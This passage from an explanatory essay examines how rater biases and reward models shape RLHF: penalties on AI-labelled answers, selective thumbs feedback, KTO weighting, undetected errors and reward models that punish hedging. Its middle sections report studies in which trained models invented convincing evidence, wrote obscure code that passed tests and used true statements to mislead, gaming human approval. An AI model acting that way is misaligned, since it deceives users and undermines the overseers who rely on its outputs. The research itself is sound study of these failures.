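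Labels have affected other AI judges less. The three models that Nahar and colleagues tested on fallacies hardly responded to them. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 conference papers, varying only the statement of how the authors had used AI. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, but none gave significantly different ratings for help with writing, coding or research. An AI judge's bias seems to vary with the task and the model, so developers who use one to compare a model's answers with human examples would be wise to hide the source of each answer. If both answers come from an AI and the judge is told so, a flat penalty lowers both ratings equally and leaves the comparison unchanged, as it does with human raters.

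### Scores, cut-offs and approval rates

A flat penalty can also affect training when a developer uses ratings as absolute scores. Suppose raters have w = 1 and the developer trains only on answers with an approval of at least 0.5. Without a flat penalty, both carpet answers pass, at 1.0 and 0.8. With c = 0.4 the thin one fails, and with c = 0.6 both do. The penalty therefore changes the training data even though the raters' preference between the answers stays the same.

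Comparing scores from different people causes a similar problem. If a rater with c = 1 scores the rich answer and a rater with c = 0 scores the thin one, the thin one scores higher, 0.8 to 0, although both raters would prefer the rich one if they compared the two directly.

Leysen and colleagues simulated how a penalty affects acceptance at a venue that takes the 27.4% of papers a single AI reviewer rates highest. They changed the statement of one accepted paper at a time to say that an AI agent had done much of the research. For the reviewers with a statistically significant effect, 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers were rejected after this change than after a second review alone. With a hypothetical, much finer rating scale for one reviewer, the difference was 77 points. The penalty matters so much here because only one paper's rating is lowered. If all papers lost the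 same amount, their ranking and the list of accepted papers would stay the same, whereas a fixed pass mark would reject more of them.

Reward models trained on pairs have a related weakness, because the labels don't determine the overall level of scores for a prompt. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *CharacterFlywheel* while improving Meta's character chatbots. They had looked for difficult prompts by selecting those with low average reward scores, but longer conversations systematically scored lower, so this selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. They switched to selecting prompts whose answers varied widely in score, a measure that stays the same when all of a prompt's scores shift by the same amount.

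Some developers use the approval rate itself as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user of Meta's assistant would react to a reply with a heart emoji, then used its predictions as one of three rewards. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. It also became more effusive, and strong optimisation could produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

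Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart. If the probability of a heart follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model, a flat penalty of 0.7 would roughly halve that probability for every reply, and so halve the difference between a better reply and a worse one. The order of the replies would stay the same, so the penalty wouldn't affect methods that simply pick the best of several replies, as Han and colleagues' method does in part. But where the size of the reward matters, the smaller difference would carry less weight against rewards for helpfulness and safety.

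### Answers that sound machine-made

Raters may know that both answers come from an AI and still dislike the one that sounds more like one. This penalty applies to particular answers, so it does not cancel out when the two are compared. If the rich carpet answer sounds machine-made and loses 0.5 for it, its chance of winning at w = 1 drops from 55% to 43%.

Book reviews show how such a penalty might arise. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) studied 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers whose pages did not disclose whether AI had written them. About 4% of the reviews suggested that it had, and these complained much more about shallow content and poor presentation than the other critical reviews did. Some reviewers pointed to evidence such as pasted chatbot replies, while others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing.

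The suspicion may therefore follow from the dislike instead of causing it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) similarly found that people tended to attribute unlabelled pictures they liked to humans, whatever their real source. A rater who marks down an answer for sounding like a machine may be objecting to padding or stock phrases, and a reward model that learns to penalise those would be an improvement. It would be a loss if the model also learned to penalise clear structure because raters associate it with chatbots.

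### Who clicks a thumb, and about what

Another problem with ratings from ordinary users is that most users never give one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a missing rating does not mean disapproval, since a satisfied user may just move on, and that some responses are more likely than others to prompt a reaction. Han and colleagues nevertheless had to count every reply without a heart as a negative example.

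Ratings can exaggerate users' low tolerance for errors because users choose whether to give them. Suppose 1,000 users receive the same answer and 100 of them notice an error. If one in five of those 100 gives a thumbs down and one in fifty of the other 900 gives a thumbs up, the answer gets 20 thumbs down and 18 thumbs up. Its approval rate is 47%, although 90% of the users saw nothing wrong. If the users who noticed the error minded it less and only one in fifty of them gave a thumbs down, the approval rate would be 90%.

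The type of conversation also affects whether users click a reaction. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bonded with the AI, and that users often gave them as a warm goodbye. Nie and colleagues noticed that users tended to skip early clarifying questions and give a thumbs up to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained on these clicks favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict the reaction from the type of conversation without assessing the reply.

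A thumbs up or down may also refer to more than the reply next to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs from users of Anthropic's Claude, notes that the feedback applies to whole conversations. If an assistant gives a wrong date in its second reply and then eight good replies, a thumbs down at the end may be a reaction to the date. Training on that thumbs down would also penalise the good replies. Nie and colleagues saw a similar problem in their reward models, which relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns.

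Some feedback rewards behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a user who praised a model after tricking it into breaking its safety rules. Nie and colleagues decided that predicted user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. They used these predictions only as additional scores for selecting training examples, and took the main reward from comparisons by trained annotators.

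### Loss aversion as a training setting

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a training method that can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly, since it needs only a good or bad label for each answer. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists who showed that people are loss-averse, meaning that a loss affects them more than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that the typical person gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains.

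For each answer, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and under the starting model. It compares r with a reference point z₀, which measures how far the policy has moved overall. Training then tries to maximise

- λ_D · σ(k(r − z₀)) for an answer that the user liked
- λ_U · σ(k(z₀ − r)) for an answer that the user disliked.

The method raises the probability of liked answers above the reference point and lowers that of disliked answers below it. The number k (β in the paper) controls how quickly the benefit levels off. The two weights adjust loss aversion. When λ_U is larger than λ_D, each thumbs down counts more than each thumbs up.

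Although KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, who described loss aversion, Ethayarajh and colleagues set the weights on liked and disliked answers to 1 by default. They generally got the best results when the liked answers had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the disliked ones, the reverse of human loss aversion. In one test they halved λ_D, the weight on liked answers, so that each disliked answer counted twice as much as a liked one. The model's score fell from 52.6 to 30.5 on difficult reasoning tasks and from 53.5 to 47.0 on school mathematics, while its coding score rose slightly. They suggest that a heavier weight on disliked answers may suit tasks where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic language. Later methods of training for factual accuracy, such as *MR-Align* (2025), build on KTO.

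These weights come from the developer, and they apply after users have decided what deserves a thumbs down. A developer can use them to offset a shortage of positive labels, but a thumbs down for an invented source gets the same weight as one for a typing error. The weights also don't correct labels that a flat penalty has changed. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that shifting the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount leaves the preferences and the optimal policy unchanged, but changes how much people value each answer if their reference point stays fixed. A user who gives a thumbs up only above a certain level of approval would therefore change some of them to a thumbs down as c rises.

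### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have varied raters' tolerance of AI errors and then trained a language model on their labels. The link between raters' tolerance and what the model learns is an inference from the mathematics of preference training and from separate studies of raters and models.

The closest experiment is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which asked people to compare short stretches of simulated driving in which a vehicle collected coins and headed for a goal. Some people learned to judge each stretch by its total score, and others by how far the driver had departed from the best possible decisions. The training brought their choices close to the standard they had learned, and changing only the wording of the question also worked in some cases. This shows that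 developers can change the standard behind a preference label, including how much a bad decision counts against a good result. However, the researchers did not study errors in written answers, and people did not always succeed in applying their training to a new task.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on labels for chatbot answers after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of them. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap in the smaller model, while the larger one required 33%. Lower tolerance would have a different effect because it changes labels in a consistent direction. Doubling w takes a 55% preference for the rich carpet answer to 31%, whereas random swaps can only move it towards 50%.

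Raters may also tolerate errors differently in an ordinary experiment than when their ratings train a model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators changed their judgements when they believed the judgements would train an AI, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. A rater who would overlook a small slip in daily life might mark it down to teach the model to avoid it.

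## Which errors raters notice and which they miss

Raters can mark an answer down only for errors they notice, so RLHF trains a model to make fewer noticeable errors. The total number of errors may fall by less, or even rise.

Suppose a model can answer in a plain style or an assertive one. Plain answers contain an error 20% of the time and raters notice 60% of those errors, so they see an error in 12% of plain answers. Assertive answers contain an error 30% of the time, but raters notice only 30% of those errors because the confident tone makes them harder to spot, so they see an error in 9% of assertive answers. If the styles are otherwise equally pleasing, raters will prefer the assertive one, although it is wrong more often.

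The problem comes from the difference between the two detection rates. If raters noticed 30% of the errors in both styles, they would see errors in 6% of plain answers and 9% of assertive ones, and the plain style would win. When raters see errors in 12% of plain answers, the assertive style wins as long as they notice fewer than 40% of its errors.

Harsher raters increase the share of wrong answers. If each noticed error lowers an answer's approval by w points, the average loss is 0.12w for a plain answer and 0.09w for an assertive one. Suppose the reward model cannot check facts and learns only these averages, and the starting model uses the two styles equally often. With β = 10, the trained policy uses the assertive style 57% of the time when w is 1 and 77% of the time when w is 4. The share of wrong answers rises from 25% before training to about 26% when w is 1 and 28% when w is 4.

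### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), an early study of real ratings, found the same pattern. Crowdworkers judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

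The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score, using a Lasso regression, which gives a weight of zero to factors that add little. Six of the ten kinds had an effect, and the four that didn't were also the rarest. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less.

These weights reflect both how much raters tolerate an error and whether they notice it. A refusal is obvious, but a rater may have to look up a claim to find that it is wrong. The people who rated quality may have missed many factual errors that they would have minded. Crowdworkers who had just checked a text for errors gave quality scores that matched the errors more closely, which suggests that inattention was part of the problem.

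In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. They also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Error found by crowdworkers | Error found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
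| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in the opposite order to the researchers. They found about 57% as many errors as the researchers in the cautious answers, but only 9% as many in the assertive ones. These ratios only roughly indicate detection rates, because the two groups may have objected to different answers and the researchers checked only a sample. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. Still, the crowdworkers missed most errors in the assertive answers even though they had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

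The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers reported about the same number of factual errors whether the language was complex or simple.

A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive the answers sounded. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality scores, which could be because people like assertive answers or because good answers sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too. If reward models themselves give hedged answers lower scores, that would add to any preference raters have for assertive answers.

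### What careful readers miss

People asked to check an answer section by section can still miss errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, medical students, AI researchers and GPT-5 checked the answers. Where they disagreed, medical experts and professional fact-checkers separately decided whether a section contained an error.

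Individual annotators caught only about 20% of the errors in the final reference labels, and the rate was low in all three groups. GPT-5 caught 71% of them according to the medical experts and 80% according to the fact-checkers. Many of the missed errors were serious. The medical experts reported a major error in 35% of the judgements they made before reading the checkers' comments.

This comparison favours GPT-5, because its suggestions helped determine which sections the experts reviewed and the experts read its comments before their final decision. Fresh runs of GPT-5 and Gemini, whose suggestions the experts had not reviewed, did less well but still found far more errors than a typical annotator. Some of the supposed errors were debatable. Pairs of medical experts judging the same section disagreed 19% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers 33%.

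Preference raters usually judge a whole answer, so they can miss even more errors. Cecil and Freedman also asked their annotators to rate the accuracy of each whole answer, and these ratings correlated at only −0.39 with the share of sections containing an error. When every section of a one- or two-section answer contained an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

Whether people catch an error also depends on its type. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in the figures, and participants could see the source table. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of conceptual errors, which required understanding the task's definitions to spot. If a model made spelling and conceptual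 errors equally often, and raters penalised both equally when they noticed them, the spelling errors would reduce its approval more than two and a half times as much.

The experiment also tested whether extra work discourages people from reporting errors. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more errors but also more correct figures. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and there was no difference in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. A rating form that requires an explanation only for criticism could discourage criticism in the same way.

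Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, though the bonus was only £0.75. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more of its errors but also rejected more correct figures. Since the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, some other trait of the sceptics may explain why they did better.

### Training that makes errors harder to find

RLHF might itself lower the share of errors that raters notice, by teaching a model to make errors that look convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading comprehension and programming.

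For the reading task, the researchers used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from Arena. For programming, they used problems from the APPS collection and rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

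People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each reading answer against the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

Training made evaluators approve more outputs but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two reading experiments and by 14.3 points in programming. The table shows the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

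| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

In the first reading experiment, the detection rate fell from 59% to 35%. Evaluators used the full three minutes on outputs from both before and after training, so less effort does not explain the drop. In programming, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

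In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that flaws in the training set-up produced much of this effect. They found that the code cut the reading passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The policy could therefore seldom work out the right answer. The reward model did not see the passages at all, so it could score arguments only on whether they sounded good. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

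When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer language model that could take longer texts and asked it to reason before answering. With those changes but the old, shortened inputs, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original experiment. The full passages therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the critique does not establish which change stopped accuracy from falling.

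In a reply published with an earlier version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that the limited information simulates real supervision, because people with little time cannot check long documents. They add that cutting inputs short is common in RLHF software. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning these restrictions.

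The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or test a corrected version of the programming experiment, where the code cut off about a third of the problems. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment still shows that training can make a model harder for people to check, but is much weaker evidence that RLHF normally has this effect when the reward model has the information to tell right answers from wrong ones.

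*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar side effect with a different method. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but the model also made more unverified claims and more often used true statements to mislead. This supports the general concern about training on approval. However, the experiment measured misleading language and satisfaction, and we can't tell from a high satisfaction rating whether the evaluator missed the misleading part.

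### Models that know more than their raters

As models improve, the errors that remain may be the ones raters are least able to notice. Suppose a model makes 150 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones in 1,000 answers. Raters notice 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 145 in total. A better model makes 10 obvious errors but still makes 50 subtle ones, and raters notice 19. The number of errors has fallen by 70%, but the number raters notice has fallen by 87%.

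Raters' harshness has less effect on the second model's scores. Doubling the penalty for errors would have lowered the scores of 145 of the first model's answers but only 19 of the second model's. Most of the remaining errors would still go unpenalised because raters don't notice them. Stricter raters would therefore do little to correct an advanced model unless something also helped them notice more errors.

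Raters who know less than the model may also mistake correct answers for errors. If a model gets 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, raters who notice 30% of errors will catch 6. If they also object to 5% of the 980 correct answers, they will penalise 49 of them. If these raters became less tolerant of errors, most of the extra penalty would fall on correct answers.

In *Bias in the Loop*, only 21% of participants recognised that one of the AI's figures was correct. Doing so required knowledge of two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. Hosking and colleagues found another kind of false alarm: crowdworkers reported more factual errors in answers paired with the wrong prompt, although the mismatch did not make the facts any less true. The researchers suspect that a poor first impression led people to expect other faults.

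### Evidence, experts and AI critics

Developers can respond by helping raters find more errors, but a higher detection rate does not always favour the more accurate style. In the opening example, raters notice 60% of the errors in plain answers and 30% of those in assertive ones. If a tool raised both rates by half, to 90% and 45%, raters would see errors in 18% of plain answers and 13.5% of assertive ones, so the assertive style's advantage would grow. If the tool instead raised both rates to 70%, raters would see errors in 14% of plain answers and 21% of assertive ones, and the plain style would have the advantage. Help is most useful for the errors that raters currently find hardest to notice.

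*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested such help at Google DeepMind. Online workers checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Working alone, they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7%. These figures include true statements correctly accepted, so they don't measure the share of errors caught.

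The human majority was more accurate than the AI on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed with its majority verdict. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the workers could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations.

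Showing workers the AI's conclusions was less useful. On the difficult sentences, seeing its reasoning and verdict helped them when it was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, but had no significant effect where it was wrong. People seem to benefit from evidence they can judge for themselves, and to be tempted to stop checking when given a verdict.

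The workers also improved with practice. In a later round, their individual accuracy without help reached 82.7%, and the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to adapt the help as raters become more skilled.

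AI critics can also find flaws that expert readers miss. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review research papers, one system found 64% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, compared with 31% for human reviews. At least 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invalid, as were at least 16.2% of those reported by another system. A rater who accepted invalid criticism without checking it would penalise good work. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) avoided this by having experts review errors suggested by a language model before adding them to a benchmark. The suggestions revealed errors that earlier human annotators had left out, although the experts could not settle every case.

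AI critics may still miss the most important errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models. A critic that resembles the policy may therefore approve the policy's mistakes, and a stronger critic will not necessarily solve the problem. Human raters remain useful where their mistakes differ from the AI's, as they did on the sentences that were difficult for Jain and colleagues' fact-checker.

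## Why reward models favour confident wording

Confident wording makes errors harder for raters to notice, and reward models also favour it directly. They tend to give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. Training on those scores can make a policy express more confidence than its accuracy warrants.

Researchers may measure a model's confidence by looking for phrases such as "I think" or "certainly", asking the model for a number such as 90%, or calculating the probability it assigns to its own answer. A model can be overconfident on one of these measures and not on another.

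### Hedges in the preference labels

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", which they call weakeners and strengtheners. An answer with neither is a plain statement.

Zhou and colleagues found weakeners, which express uncertainty, in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners, which express certainty, were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When the researchers compared texts in pairs, they found that raters had chosen plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners, and texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They conclude that raters disliked uncertainty but did not favour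 emphatic certainty.

Raters preferred texts without weakeners only mildly, choosing a text with one about 47% of the time. But if they favour the unhedged version of an answer by 53 to 47 and the starting model hedges half the time, a policy trained with β = 10 hedges only 23% of the time.

The reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedges much more heavily than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between strengtheners and weakeners implies that raters would choose the strengthened opening 94% of the time, but the labels show only a slight preference. The test may explain part of the difference, because raters judged whole texts, in which a hedge is one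 feature among many, while the reward model scored only openings.

The trained models fit the same pattern. When prompted to express their certainty, the original versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more weakeners than strengtheners, as did a version of GPT-3 with only supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The versions trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues found a similar tendency at each stage but did not follow it through a single system, since OpenAI and Meta trained these models and the reward model came from the open-source project OpenAssistant.

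The label counts also don't show whether the hedged texts were less accurate. In another part of the study, nine models answered multiple-choice questions and indicated how certain they were. Their answers were right 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% when they expressed uncertainty. If hedged texts in the preference datasets also contained more errors, raters may have rejected some of them for the errors.

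### Plain answers as confident answers

Raters who prefer plain statements can still make a model sound too sure, because readers treat plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening of an imaginary AI assistant's reply, and asked them whether to rely on the assistant or look up the answer later. Participants relied on the assistant about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about as often when it was plain. When the opening expressed uncertainty, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

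Three more groups of 25 saw Marvin's full answers to 50 questions and received feedback after each decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up instead. For the first group, Marvin used strengtheners only when it was right and weakeners only when it was wrong, and participants made the correct decision 97% of the time.

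For the second group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers within the first 20 questions. Participants made the correct decision 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though Marvin's wording had become reliable. The third group saw five correct answers with needless hedges. They did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. The groups were small, and the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

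The experiment suggests that overconfident errors do lasting damage to people's ability to use a model's answers. A preference label can reflect immediate annoyance at a hedge but not this later harm.

### How reward models score uncertainty

Researchers can separate the effect of confidence on a reward model's score from the effect of quality by keeping the answer the same and changing only the confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added a random confidence score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence, and included an instruction explaining the scale.

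The researchers first tested a conventional reward model and a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which can also serve as a reward model. Both preferred the high-confidence version of an answer, whether the answer was the better or the worse one. When the researchers gave the better answer low confidence and the worse answer high confidence, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

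The reward models must have generalised this preference from features of the answers raters preferred, perhaps their plain or assertive wording. Accuracy cannot explain it, because the two versions contained the same answer. Raters probably did not teach it directly either, since Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack explicit confidence scores.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether newer reward models still had this problem. They examined five, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a more recent benchmark. For each question, they compared a correct answer (C), the same answer with a hedge (C+U), an incorrect answer with a hedge (I+U) and the incorrect answer without one (I). The hedge was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four as

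r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

A reward model can reasonably score a correct answer lower when it is hedged, because the hedge makes the answer less useful. But it should score any correct answer above any incorrect one, hedged or not, and it should score an incorrect answer higher when that answer admits doubt.

The reward models often violated the second and third parts of the ordering. They ranked a correct answer above an unhedged incorrect one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer was hedged. The benchmark leader, Skywork-Llama-8B, ranked the hedged correct answer above the unhedged incorrect one only 46% of the time on MMLU, a set of exam questions. When both answers were incorrect, it ranked the unhedged one higher about 98% of the time.

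Skywork-Llama-8B also penalised hedging about equally whether or not it could identify the correct answer. It scored a plain correct answer above a hedged one 99.7% of the time when it could, and 98.6% of the time when it could not. There were exceptions among the other models. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged version of an incorrect answer above the plain version 63% of the time.

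The OpenAssistant reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested showed the smallest drop, 9.4 points. This older model performed at chance level on school mathematics even without hedges, so it had less accuracy to lose. Its smaller drop doesn't mean it is better at judging uncertainty.

### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections for training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training. For each prompt, it takes a chosen and a rejected answer and makes a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of both. It then minimises

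−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

The first term trains the reward model to score the chosen answer higher when it is stated with high confidence, and the second trains it to score the rejected answer higher when it is stated with low confidence. PPO-M needs no new labels, but it uses "chosen" as a substitute for "correct". If both answers are wrong, it still trains the reward model to reward high confidence in the less bad one.

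The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores while the policy trains. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, obtains the score r̂ for the rest, and compares it with a running average of recent scores, m. With the confidence s expressed as a number from 0 to 1, the new reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the average score is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 receives a reward of 1.9 if the policy states 90% confidence and 1.1 if it states 10%. For an answer that scores 0.5, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.9. High confidence therefore increases the reward only when the reward model scores the answer above average. If the reward model gives a wrong answer an above-average score, the correction increases the reward for stating high confidence in it.

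The researchers measured the results with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. A model that is right 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence has an error of 0.20. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, when the model answered without first writing out its reasoning.

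| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.208 | 71.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% |
| Ordinary PPO, with requests for confidence during training | 0.222 | 77.5% |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 77.1% |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 77.0% |

Both corrections helped, but the table is mixed evidence for the claim that RLHF causes overconfidence. Leng and colleagues say ordinary PPO worsens calibration, yet with Llama3-8B it lowered the calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons. The changes for the other model, Mistral-7B, were mostly small.

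Rising accuracy explains much of the improvement in calibration. On school mathematics with written reasoning, ordinary PPO raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced its calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident at every level, these figures imply that its average stated confidence was already about 98% after supervised training and rose to nearly 100% after PPO.

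The third row of the table is better evidence that the policy picks up the reward model's bias. In that version, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the policy to state its confidence, and the uncorrected reward model scored the answers. The policy's calibration error rose above the supervised model's, and judging from the figures, its stated confidence was nearly 100%. PPO-M used the same prompts with a corrected reward model and had about half the calibration error of the uncorrected version.

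Fein and colleagues developed a correction that changes the reward model's internal calculations without retraining it. It removes a "hedging direction" from the activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes an answer:

1. Write each answer in a plain and a hedged version, keeping the question and the answer the same.
2. Record the activations in the reward model's final layer, just before it converts them into a score.
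3. Subtract the average activations for the plain versions from those for the hedged versions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p.
4. For a new answer with activations h, calculate how far they extend along p and subtract that part: h′ = h − α(p·h)p. At α = 1, this removes the whole component along p.
5. Calculate the score from h′ instead of h.

The corrected model can still score hedged and plain versions differently because hedging also changes the activations in directions other than p. Some of these changes reflect whether the model can identify the correct answer. After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain correct answer on MMLU 65% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 34% of the time when it could not. Across the five models, the average accuracy penalty for a hedge almost disappeared, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed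 at 70.1%.

The correction can also go too far. After it, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version about a third of the time even when it could identify the correct answer, so it might teach a policy to hedge needlessly. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to answers and removed the directions for these labels. At α = 1, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half as much left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation intact, so a developer would have to choose the strength separately for each model.

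These experiments used questions with checkable answers, so the researchers could tell whether a hedge was appropriate. The researchers did not train a policy with the corrected reward models, and it is unclear how much the correction would reduce a chatbot's overconfidence.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

When software can check an answer, a developer can reward calibration directly. The usual reward, however, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a model loses no reward by stating 100% confidence.

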